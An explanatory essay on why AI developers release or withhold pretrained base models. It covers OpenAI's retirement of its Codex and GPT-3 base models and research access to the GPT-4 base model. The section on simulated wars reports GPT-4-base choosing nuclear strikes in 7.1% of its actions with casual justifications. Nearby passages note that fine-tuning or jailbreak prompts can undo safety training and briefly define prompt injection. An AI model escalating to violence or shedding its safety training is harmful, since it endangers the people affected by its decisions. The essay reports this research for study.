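# Why AI developers withhold or release pretrained base models

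## What is a base model, and what does it mean to release one?

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage of training in which it learns to continue text, but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. Every chatbot like ChatGPT started as a base model, though most of its users never see it in that form. Developers differ widely in whether they release base models. OpenAI once sold access to several, later withdrew them, and let only selected researchers use the base version of GPT-4. Other companies that keep their strongest models on their own servers now rarely offer a base model. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published base models for anyone to download. The reasons for these choices depend on what a base model can do and what a developer gives up by releasing one.

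### Pretraining and post-training

For pretraining, a developer gathers a very large body of text (web pages, books, academic papers, computer code) and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage up to some point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of T tokens, training drives down this loss:

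$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and p is the probability the model assigned to the actual token x_t, given all the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 to the sum, and a token assigned 1/100 adds 4.6.

Nothing in the formula refers to truth or usefulness. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistakes, and they found such passages in the pretraining data of an open model. A base model can therefore continue a textbook well by giving a wrong answer and then explaining why it is wrong, even though this fails a person who wanted the right answer.

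Post-training changes what a model is trained to produce. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to push the fine-tuned model towards outputs that the reward model scored highly. Developers now also reward models for correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems, sometimes starting directly from the base model.

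Training the final InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI says this training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, arguing that so little extra training could hardly teach it much that was new.

### One question, two models

A sample published with *Aligning language models to follow instructions* shows how a base model differs from one trained to follow instructions. OpenAI asked GPT-3, the base model, and InstructGPT to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. InstructGPT began its reply by saying that people went to the moon. GPT-3 produced four similar requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old.

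Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) why a base model may respond to a request with another request: "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." On a webpage, a line asking for a simple explanation of the moon landing may well belong to a list of exercises, so the next line is likely to be another exercise.

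GPT-3 may still have been able to provide information about the moon landing. A user can often get an answer from a base model by writing the beginning of a document in which an answer should come next, such as a few questions with their answers followed by the new question. Ouyang and colleagues found that this technique, called few-shot prompting, narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to few-shot GPT-3's 71% of the time.

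### Where a model's abilities come from

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a large model before and after post-training. OpenAI gave both versions of GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%. The post-trained model scored higher on 13 exams and lower on 15. Scores rose from 58.3% to 71.7% on AP Chemistry, a US high-school exam at first-year college level, and from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12, a mathematics contest. On AP Microeconomics, the score fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of these changes look bigger than they are because the tests are short. The AMC 12 rise is three questions out of 25, and the microeconomics drop is four out of 30.

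The averages suggest, as OpenAI concludes, that GPT-4 had the knowledge it needed for these exams before post-training. But the test suited a base model unusually well. The sample prompt is laid out like an answer key, with five solved problems followed by a sixth whose explanation the model has to supply, so a base model can answer simply by continuing the document. OpenAI offered no such comparison for essays and other free responses, because its method for those probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than the older GPT-3.5, while post-training brought a large improvement.

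The same report shows that the GPT-4 base model was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and that post-training significantly reduced its calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. The result fits how the models are trained. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token occurs, while a reward for answers that people like does not encourage this match. The base version may therefore be better for someone who wants to know how sure a model is rather than hold a conversation with it.

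The exam result may not carry over to models of 2026, because it concerns post-training aimed mainly at human preferences, whereas reasoning models go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested this newer kind of training on small open models. The base model Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of a set of competition mathematics problems on a single try. It solved 78% when given the first two tokens of its response (a full stop with a blank line, then the word "Okay"), compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. That training had made the model much more likely to start its responses this way on its own, but had changed comparatively little about how it continued.

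So the model had this ability before reinforcement learning, though it did not necessarily come from ordinary web text. The late stage of Olmo's pretraining included synthetic reasoning traces, which are machine-written examples of working through a problem, and 83% of them open with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that late-stage data and retrained the model. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on the same problems, up from 2.4% without the edit. The result shows that a plain test can badly underrate a base model, which supports Chan and colleagues' warning that researchers cannot treat a base model's output as a sincere attempt at the right answer. But Olmo-3-7B is a small model, and the result does not settle how much a frontier developer's far larger post-training effort adds.

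Even the assistant's manner seems to come partly from pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. When researchers shifted the activity of the matching base models in that direction, the base models began to describe themselves as a helpful human might. The association with being an AI came later, in post-training.

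Someone who receives a base model probably gets most of the knowledge of the assistant built on it, usually without the training to refuse harmful requests. The marginal risk of a release, meaning the danger it adds beyond what people can already do without it, is a separate question.

### Why "base" has become a blurred label

The definition at the start assumes a clear boundary between pretraining and post-training. Many developers now add a stage between them, usually called midtraining, on a smaller and more specialised mix of data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the data often include text already formatted as instructions and responses. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), coding models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next and GLM-5 are midtrained on hundreds of billions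 of tokens, including records of models using software tools.

The Chinese video company Bilibili ran a controlled test of how instruction data in pretraining affect a small model. According to *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the company finished pretraining the same partly trained model twice, once on natural text alone and once with 7% instruction data added. The added data raised the MMLU score from 43.75 to 51.21 and more than doubled the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 12.81 to 28.89, but lowered the score on another benchmark, HellaSwag. Most developers would call both results base models, and the paper notes that public reports rarely state whether pretraining included instruction data. Bilibili released a "Pure" base model without such data alongside its ordinary one so that others can compare them.

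Training data can also blur the "base model" label without any decision by the developer, because the web now contains a great deal of chatbot-written text. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model. Outsiders cannot rule out that newer base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' output. Refusals can also appear before post-training. Wang and colleagues found that the same opening that helped Olmo's base model with mathematics also made it refuse more selectively, which brought it closer to the behaviour of its post-trained versions.

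A "base" model published in 2026 may therefore already reason at length or behave partly like an assistant. The label still means that the developer has not yet trained the model to act as an assistant by default, but it is a less reliable guide to what the model has learned than it was in the days of GPT-3.

### The steps of access

"Releasing" a model can mean several things. The steps below, ordered from least access to most, apply to both base models and assistants.

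| Step | What people outside can do | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Read whatever the developer reports about the model | Everything |
| Approved researchers | Send text to the model on the developer's servers, for agreed purposes | Any person's or project's access |
| Public hosted completions | Send text from an ordinary account and receive the continuation | Any account's access, or the whole service |
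| Hosted fine-tuning | Also train a customised copy, which stays on the developer's servers | The same, including the customised copies |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study, alter and pass on the model | Further downloads from official channels, but no existing copy |

At the three hosted steps, the developer keeps control of the model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that the operator of a hosted model can monitor its use, limit how much anyone sends, and block users at any time. The developer can also withdraw the model, though not the text that users have already collected. For users, the risk is that a hosted model can change without notice or disappear. This is a particular problem for researchers, who may need the same model years later to repeat an experiment.

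Hosted fine-tuning gives users more control than prompting alone because they can change how the model behaves, but less than having the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) describes it as more restrictive and more costly than working with the weights, and the developer decides which methods to offer. Users of a hosted service may also be unable to see information that matters for research, such as the model's internal activity.

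Publishing the weights is the one step that a developer cannot take back. Kapoor and colleagues explain that the developer can ask websites to stop distributing the files but cannot revoke copies that people already hold, and those people can share them further. By default, the developer also can no longer see how people use the model. A licence can forbid certain uses, but a malicious user can ignore it. Limiting downloads to approved people is also hard to enforce, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as evidence.

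A downloadable model can still be hard to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B, even in a compressed format, takes at least eight high-end Nvidia chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Many people will instead rent hardware or use a hosting company. The expense reduces the number of people who can exploit a very large model at home, but it doesn't restore the developer's control.

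Hosting a base model and publishing its weights are separate decisions. OpenAI sold completions from GPT-3 without publishing the weights. A developer can also publish weights and leave hosting to platforms such as Together or Amazon Bedrock, or publish the weights of an assistant but withhold those of the base model it was made from. Arguments against publishing base weights, particularly the argument that publication is irreversible, therefore do not necessarily apply to letting people use a base model on the developer's own servers.

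## What happened to code-davinci-002 and OpenAI's other base models?

From June 2020 until September 2026, OpenAI let customers send text to base models on its servers. The first were four sizes of GPT-3, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci. The most capable base model it offered was probably code-davinci-002, which it withdrew from general use in March 2023 with three days' notice. Two later base models, davinci-002 and babbage-002, remained available until 2026.

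### A base model offered as a coding tool

OpenAI trained code-davinci-002 on a great deal of code, but not to act as an assistant. It is easy to mistake for a specialised coding assistant because it belonged to Codex, a family of models for writing code that OpenAI launched in 2021 as a free limited beta. The software developer Simon Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, described Codex as a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for code. However, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its record of retired models, lists code-davinci-002 under "Base GPT models", next to ada, babbage, curie and davinci. According to *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), code-davinci-002 was also the base for text-davinci-002, a model trained to follow instructions.

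Researchers used code-davinci-002 for much more than programming. *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022) applied Codex to commonsense reasoning, and *Improving Language Models via Plug-and-Play Retrieval Feedback* (2023) used code-davinci-002 to answer questions. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* used the model because, apart from GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, it had the best results on several long reasoning problems. In informal trials, it also reasoned more consistently than text-davinci-002, the instruction-following model built on it.

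*The Magic of IF* (2023) compared Codex with text-davinci-002 on counterfactual reasoning, where a model has to adapt a story's ending to a changed premise. Given one worked example, Codex scored 74.3 on BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference answer, and text-davinci-002 scored 53.5. BLEU scores are probably higher for models that leave most of the original ending alone. ChatGPT and GPT-4 also wrote coherent endings, but they added a lot of detail and kept little of the original. Even so, the result helps explain why some researchers preferred the base model to the products that OpenAI was promoting.

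### Three days' notice

On March 20, 2023, OpenAI emailed users to say that it would end support for Codex on March 23. A thread on the company's forum, *Who is still using Codex?*, reproduces the email. In it, OpenAI described Codex as a free limited beta, cited the progress of the newer GPT-3.5 models on coding tasks, and encouraged all customers to move to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a chat model.

Developers in the thread objected that the chat model was a poor substitute. One was sending Codex prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, but GPT-3.5-Turbo had a limit of 4,096. Another had spent time working out which prompts suited Codex, then found they did not work with the chat model. Willison called the decision "a major strategic misstep", saying it had shaken confidence in OpenAI just as competition from other vendors and open models was growing.

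*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) provides some evidence on how much notice users need. Kim studied public GitHub projects that moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models between 2024 and 2026. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. The share was 89% for Anthropic models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. It was 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice, although leaving that service required a larger rewrite, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead. Three days' notice would have left almost no time to prepare.

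But Kim's results also suggest that Willison's worry about lost customers may have been overstated. Only 8% of the changes that named a new model switched to another provider. However, most of those projects could switch to a similar, newer model from the same company, an option that Codex users who wanted a base model of the same quality didn't have.

### The 96 papers

Researchers had another problem, because many had already published results that depended on the model. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) tried to count these papers by searching arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, for computer science papers written after August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract. They found 96.

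They considered this an undercount because it left out papers submitted elsewhere or still in draft. It would also miss papers that used Codex without naming it in the abstract. But a paper can mention Codex in its abstract without relying on it for its results, and the search did not separate code-davinci-002 from the other Codex models. The count is better evidence for the article's statement that "about a hundred" papers had used Codex than for its later claim that "hundreds" would no longer be reproducible.

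Kapoor and Narayanan's argument does not depend on the exact number. Small changes in a model can have large effects on what people build with it, so checking an experiment requires the exact model the original researchers used. If a second team repeats the experiment on a newer model and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models simply differ. At the time, OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months. Kapoor and Narayanan also pointed out that GPT-3.5 was worse than Codex in some settings, which made it a doubtful replacement even for new work.

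The first experiments in *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) used code-davinci-002 to write tests that reproduce known software bugs. After the public lost access to the model, the paper compared two versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo. The March 2023 version performed about as well as code-davinci-002, reproducing 164 bugs, while the June version reproduced only 72 under the same conditions. The June version wrote whole test files, which the researchers' software could not process because it expected a single test.

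In this case, the researchers found the cause by reading the outputs, so Kapoor and Narayanan slightly overstate the problem when they say there is no way to know. But the researchers were comparing models on their own experiment, with their own software. An outside team with only the published paper and a newer model would have had more trouble finding the cause. The researchers also concluded that the newer version responded less to few-shot prompting.

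Studies with human participants are especially vulnerable to model shutdowns because they take a long time to run. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) describes a study of how students write prompts for Codex. The study was half finished when OpenAI announced the shutdown. The researchers kept access, but they now recommend against using proprietary models for this kind of work, while acknowledging that the alternatives may perform worse and require expensive hardware.

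### A reprieve for researchers

OpenAI initially responded that Codex had never been a regular product. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick as saying that OpenAI had never charged for Codex, had kept it in a limited beta and had heavily restricted its use from the start. This response has some merit, since *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* had already noted in 2022 that free research access might not last. The beta label may excuse OpenAI from promising long-term support, but the published results are still just as hard to check.

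Within days, OpenAI changed course. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model," and promised to keep supporting it for researchers. Kilpatrick directed researchers to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program in a Twitter thread started by jkronand (2023), who had been writing a tutorial based on code-davinci-002.

Kapoor and Narayanan thought this was not enough. Researchers had to fill in a form, and OpenAI decided whom to approve. It had not explained who counted as a researcher, how long approval would take or how many people it would accept. Access would also last only "for a limited period of time", and OpenAI gave no end date. Even if OpenAI approved every application in 2023, a reader who wanted to check a Codex paper years later would still be unable to. The program still exists, but OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* now describes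 it as a source of credits for the company's products.

The model kept running after March 23, 2023, the shutdown date still listed in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a 15-minute interruption on June 2. In September 2023, *EchoPrompt* (2023) still described code-davinci-002 as publicly accessible, but in November the bug-reproduction paper described it as no longer available to the public. Both papers may describe the same arrangement, in which only approved researchers had access.

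Some outsiders got access to code-davinci-002 through an intermediary. A forum post, *Researchers and writers can apply for proxy access*, invited AI safety researchers and creative writers to apply. The post called the model "the GPT-3.5 base model" and recommended a tool that generates many continuations of a text and arranges them as a tree, so that the writer can choose which to develop. This use has little to do with programming, and a chat model would not have been an obvious replacement for the base model.

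The reprieve ended on January 4, 2024, the second shutdown date in OpenAI's record. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, followed a separate timetable. Microsoft says it first planned to retire the older models on July 5, 2024, and later moved the date up to June 14. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* states that customers could no longer set up code-davinci-002 after July 6, 2023, but those who already had it could keep using it until the retirement date. Some Azure customers therefore had the model for almost 15 months after OpenAI first planned to shut it down.

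### davinci-002 and babbage-002

On July 6, 2023, OpenAI announced that it would retire its remaining GPT-3 base models in six months. It wanted customers to move from the Completions API, which takes a piece of text and returns a continuation, to the newer Chat Completions API, which takes a series of messages labelled by speaker. The change made it harder to study a model's confidence, because the chat service did not yet return the probabilities of individual tokens. OpenAI said it was working on adding them.

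OpenAI did provide new base models. Babbage-002 would replace ada and babbage, and davinci-002 would replace curie and davinci. Software that used the old names would switch automatically on January 4, 2024, but customers who had fine-tuned the old models had to repeat the fine-tuning on a new one. For davinci users, the price fell from $20 to $2 per million tokens.

OpenAI's July announcement did not list code-davinci-002 among the models to be replaced, but the company's *Deprecations* record includes it under the same date, with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as the replacement. That model accepts plain text, but OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, much like InstructGPT. Code-davinci-002 therefore had no base successor, unlike the smaller and older base models.

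OpenAI did little to promote the new models. On its *davinci-002* product page, it rates the model's intelligence as "Low" and says that most customers should use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In a 2024 forum thread, *How to request the older models davinci-002 and babbage-002?*, one user wrote that extensive fine-tuning was the only way to make them useful. By then OpenAI had announced, on August 29, 2024, that customers could not start new fine-tuning of either model after October 28. Existing fine-tuned versions continued to work.

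Azure dropped both models on January 27, 2025, Microsoft's list of retired models shows. OpenAI kept them for another 20 months. On September 26, 2025, it announced that it would shut them down on September 28, 2026, and in April 2026 it added that the fine-tuned versions would go on October 23. Users on the company's forum protested in *Deprecation notice* (2026), where one asked OpenAI to spare the fine-tuned models that people had spent so much time adjusting. (OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning service to existing customers in January 2027.)

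OpenAI appears to have shut down davinci-002 and babbage-002 as planned on September 28, 2026, which seems to have left ordinary customers with no base model on its service. Both models and their fine-tuned versions were on OpenAI's list of models awaiting shutdown in August 2026 but were gone from it in November. The November list named no other base model. It leaves out models that OpenAI has no plans to retire, but a forum user's July 2026 inventory of the language models that would survive the announced shutdowns also contained no base model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, so private arrangements are possible, as they were for the GPT-4 base model.

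### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI explained most of these decisions, though briefly:

| Notice | What OpenAI was ending | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Codex, including code-davinci-002 | Newer models had advanced at coding; OpenAI wanted to "increase our investment in our latest and most capable models" |
| July 2023 | The GPT-3 base models and older instruction-following models | More investment in the chat service, and efforts to "optimize our compute capacity" |
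| August 2024 | New fine-tuning of davinci-002 and babbage-002 | None in the deprecation record |
| September 2025 | davinci-002 and babbage-002 | "Declining usage", reliability, and an easier choice of models for developers |
| April 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of both | Reliability and an easier choice of models |

OpenAI has updated the recommended replacements in its record, so they are a poor guide to its thinking at the time. The record now lists GPT-4o as the replacement for the Codex models that OpenAI planned to shut down in March 2023. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and OpenAI's original email to users recommended GPT-3.5-Turbo. The September 2025 notice now lists gpt-5.4-mini, a model from March 2026.

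OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The best-known figure supporting it comes from the July 2023 announcement, in which OpenAI said that its four-month-old chat service accounted for 97% of the use of its GPT models through the API. OpenAI did not say whether it was counting requests, tokens or revenue. The remaining 3% also included instruction-following models such as text-davinci-003, so the share of base models was presumably smaller still. Keeping a model available requires computing hardware even when few people use it, and OpenAI said in the same announcement that how quickly it could expand access to GPT-4 depended on available computing power.

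But OpenAI's own choices helped reduce demand for base models. It offered GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 through the chat service, and GPT-3.5-Turbo cost about a tenth as much as davinci. Use of davinci-002 later declined, after OpenAI had advised most customers to use something else and stopped them from starting new fine-tuning. The usage figures show that few customers were using the base models on offer, but they are much weaker evidence of how many would have wanted a base version of GPT-4.

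None of these notices lists misuse as a reason, though OpenAI's deprecation record begins with a general remark about safety: "As we launch safer and more capable models, we regularly retire older models." In the July 2023 announcement, OpenAI also said that the chat format lowers the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an application passes to a model. That is a risk to the application and its users, separate from the risk that a customer will use a base model to cause harm. One developer in the Codex thread suspected, without offering evidence, that OpenAI wanted to phase out text completion so that it could put more guardrails around its models.

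OpenAI's handling of the retirements also gives little sign that it was concerned about misuse. Its current policy allows shorter notice when safety requires it, but davinci-002 and babbage-002 had a full year's notice, twice the usual minimum. When OpenAI first withdrew code-davinci-002, it recommended other models for their performance and cost, and Azure customers kept access. It also retired many assistants and reasoning models over the same period, including text-davinci-003, GPT-4 and o1, so it was not singling out base models.

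OpenAI stopped making new base models available, so customers who lost davinci-002 had no other base model to move to, whereas those who lost GPT-4 could move to a stronger assistant. OpenAI had signalled this in July 2023, when it said it had no plans to publicly release new models through the Completions API. It argued that a more structured prompt often gives better results and that chat could handle the vast majority of earlier uses. It did not discuss people who wanted a base model for its own sake, or say whether GPT-4's greater abilities had made it more cautious about offering one.

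## Who could use the GPT-4 base model, and for what?

OpenAI never put the base version of GPT-4 on general sale. In a March 2023 tweet, Sam Altman offered researchers access to it, around the time he promised they could keep using Codex. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI chose who could use it. People with access tried it on medical exams, a board game and simulated wars, and at least one user spent long sessions writing with it.

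### How researchers applied

People applied for access through OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which also handled Codex. On an early, undated version of the form, OpenAI asked which of the models "available for researchers" the applicant wanted. It also asked for research questions, a brief design, a timeline, a budget, the number of people who would need access, and any past work it should read. It prioritized research on the responsible use of AI and its risks, and encouraged applications from people early in their careers and those with little funding.

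The form listed OpenAI's preferred topics but no standard that an application had to meet. OpenAI warned that it had so many requests that it would reply only to the people it selected, so applicants who heard nothing could not tell whether they had been rejected or were still waiting. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* objected that outsiders could not know who would qualify for Codex access, and that objection therefore applied to the GPT-4 base model too.

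The base model was still on the form more than a year after Altman's offer. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Researcher Access Grant*, an applicant listed the three choices: GPT-4 access, GPT-4 base access and GPT-4 fine-tuning. The post mentions GPT-4o mini, which was released in July 2024, and was online by January 2025. The applicant found the choices odd because GPT-4 was so outdated, and asked whether anyone had received credits for newer models instead. The form shows that people could still request the base model, but not that OpenAI was still approving requests.

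OpenAI also limited what users could show others. A user who goes by janus wrote that they were still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share text from the model, and blanked out a favourite passage. Readers therefore had to take some early descriptions of the model on trust. A paper from January 2024 does quote the model's output. OpenAI may have given those researchers permission, or its terms may have changed or differed between users.

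### Medical exams

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), one of the first published tests of the base model, compared it with the released GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, and the fifth worked at OpenAI, so their access is little evidence of how the program treated outsiders.

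The questions came from official practice materials for the US medical licensing exams and from four public collections of medical questions. The researchers ran each test with no worked examples in the prompt and again with five. They also used a setting that pushed the model to answer with one of the option letters, which kept the base model from replying with another question.

The base model did better on almost every test. The released model scored higher only on professional medicine with five examples. On one set of practice questions for the second step of the licensing exam, the base model scored 90.6% without examples, compared with 84.8% for the released model. With five examples, the scores were 91.5% and 89.5%. Nori and colleagues put the base model's overall advantage at 3–5%. In a simple average of the 18 pairs of scores they published, its lead is 3.7 percentage points without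 examples and 2.5 points with five.

Nori and colleagues suggest that training GPT-4 to be safe and to follow instructions may have reduced its accuracy. OpenAI's own exam comparison had found almost no difference on average, so any loss probably varies by subject. Part of the gap may also come from the prompts, which the researchers wrote as a document to complete for the base model and reworked as a conversation for the released model. Five examples about other patients narrowed the gap, which should not have happened if post-training had erased medical knowledge. The released model may have retained that knowledge but been slightly worse at giving its answers as a single letter.

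### A board game about disarmament

Outside researchers put the base model in a more demanding setting. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. In the original game, one country's gain is another's loss. In the new version, each country earns a point every year for each supply centre (a territory that supports armies) it controls, minus a point for each military unit it has. All the countries can therefore do better by disarming, but a country that disarms may tempt its neighbours to attack.

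The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4's base and post-trained versions. In the main tests, one model played all seven countries in a game lasting ten years, and the researchers ran five games for each model. They scored cooperation as follows:

$$W = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{7} u_i\right)^{1/7}$$

Here u is a country's total points divided by the number of years. Multiplying the countries' results rewards games in which they all do well, since one country with no points makes the whole score zero.

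The post-trained GPT-4 had the highest score of the six models, and many of the others did no better than players that chose their moves at random. Mukobi and colleagues do not discuss the base model separately in their main analysis. They found that the models' players were generally too trusting. When they introduced a player designed to attack once the others had disarmed, its victims kept attributing peaceful motives to it long after it had started taking their territory.

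### Simulated wars

Mukobi also worked on a better-known study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which the base model could start a simulated nuclear war. The study compared GPT-4-base with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat. The researchers thanked OpenAI for researcher access, as Mukobi and colleagues had done in their earlier paper.

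Each simulation had eight fictional nations named after colours. The researchers loosely modelled them on real countries and gave some conflicting goals, such as recovering lost territory. The same language model made the decisions for all eight. A simulation lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, each nation could choose up to three actions and send any number of messages. The 27 possible actions ranged from trade negotiations and disarmament to cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear strikes.

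On each turn, the model had to write out its private reasoning in under 250 words and then list its actions in machine-readable JSON. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences for the next day's prompt. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention that this was a simulation. They ran ten simulations per model in each of three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyberattack, or, in the neutral scenario, no incident.

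To compare the results, Rivera and colleagues sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave an action at level x a score of 2ˣ − 4. A de-escalating action therefore scored −2, an ordinary one 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and a nuclear attack 60. They added up each nation's score for a turn and averaged across the nations. The neutral scenario produced these results:

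| Model | Non-violent escalation (share of actions) | Violent escalation | Nuclear attacks | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-base | 11.6% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 20.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |

The starting scenario made little difference to the base model's behavior. Nuclear attacks made up 7.1% of its actions after an invasion and 6.7% after a cyberattack, and its average escalation scores were 20.0 and 17.6. In the neutral scenario, it launched about one nuclear strike for every three messages it sent. Its stated reasons could be casual, as when it wrote "We have it! Let's use it" to justify an attack after remarking that many countries have nuclear weapons.

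GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral scenario was slightly higher than the base model's, but it took about twice as many actions, and very few of them were nuclear. Nuclear attacks contributed roughly 11 of the base model's 19 points and less than one of GPT-3.5's.

Rivera and colleagues reported the base model's results separately for several reasons. It had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, so they expected its answers to be less precise and less safe. They also did not consider it representative of the models that companies deploy. The base model could also take in less text at once, so they left out the record of past actions and gave it only summaries of the consequences. After testing variations in the prompt, they concluded that this omission did not significantly change the results.

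The base model may have chosen carelessly rather than aggressively. A player picking blindly from 27 actions would choose each of them about 3.7% of the time, which is far above GPT-3.5's rate of nuclear attacks. Unlike Mukobi and colleagues' comparison, Rivera and colleagues' had no random player, so there is no way to tell from it how much of the violence came from poor judgement and how much from a failure to treat the list as a serious choice. The setting also matters, since both studies used the same versions of all five models, yet the players were too trusting in the board game and too quick to escalate in the war simulations.

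Rivera and colleagues argued that the base model's results were still worth knowing because others had shown that fine-tuning, or prompts that get around refusals, could fairly easily undo a model's safety training. This is a reasonable concern, but the base model is an imperfect stand-in for an assistant whose safety training has been undone. Such an assistant can still follow instructions, so it might well play the game more competently and launch fewer pointless attacks, but it would also be more useful to someone who wanted it to attack.

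### One user's impressions

The most detailed public description of what the model was like to use comes from janus, who had written extensively with OpenAI's earlier base models. The description records one user's impressions, mostly from chat messages, and janus had held only two long, open-ended sessions with the model. It is useful mainly because exam scores do not measure what a model is like to use.

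janus usually generated four continuations of 100 tokens each, chose one, and repeated the process from there. With code-davinci-002, choosing among continuations was enough to steer a text almost anywhere. GPT-4's base model was harder to steer, and small changes to the prompt had larger effects. Once the text seemed to imply something, adding a little evidence against it often failed to change the direction.

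Flaws in a prompt also mattered more than with earlier base models, which tended to work a contradiction into a stranger story. The GPT-4 base model would "bug out", as janus put it. Sometimes it produced a complaint about the gibberish it had just written and then ended the text. A dull prompt usually led to a dull continuation. So did a prompt written by a chatbot, which could leave the model stuck in a similarly narrow style.

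But janus found the model far more capable than code-davinci-002 when the prompt was good, a bigger improvement than from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002. At least one of the four continuations was nearly always worth keeping, even on technical subjects where the older models often wrote nonsense. Given a few carefully written paragraphs, the model could also imitate janus's voice and views fairly well. With less text, it made mistakes that people also make, such as assuming the writer was a more typical member of a group. It also usually assumed the text was written in 2020 or 2021.

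Another commenter suggested that a model trained on more and better text would form stronger expectations from small details in a prompt. That fits how pretraining works, since any clue about who wrote a text, when and for whom can improve predictions of what comes next. But janus did not run a controlled comparison, and a person who chooses the best of four continuations at every step also shapes the result.

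If janus was right about the model's sensitivity to prompts, the war simulations may understate what it could do. Rivera and colleagues gave it a long list of instructions and required it to answer in JSON, which suits an assistant better than a model that continues documents. The model might have played very differently if the prompt had been written as the minutes of a cautious government's crisis meeting. The researchers described their testing of different prompts as limited.

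### What OpenAI offers researchers now

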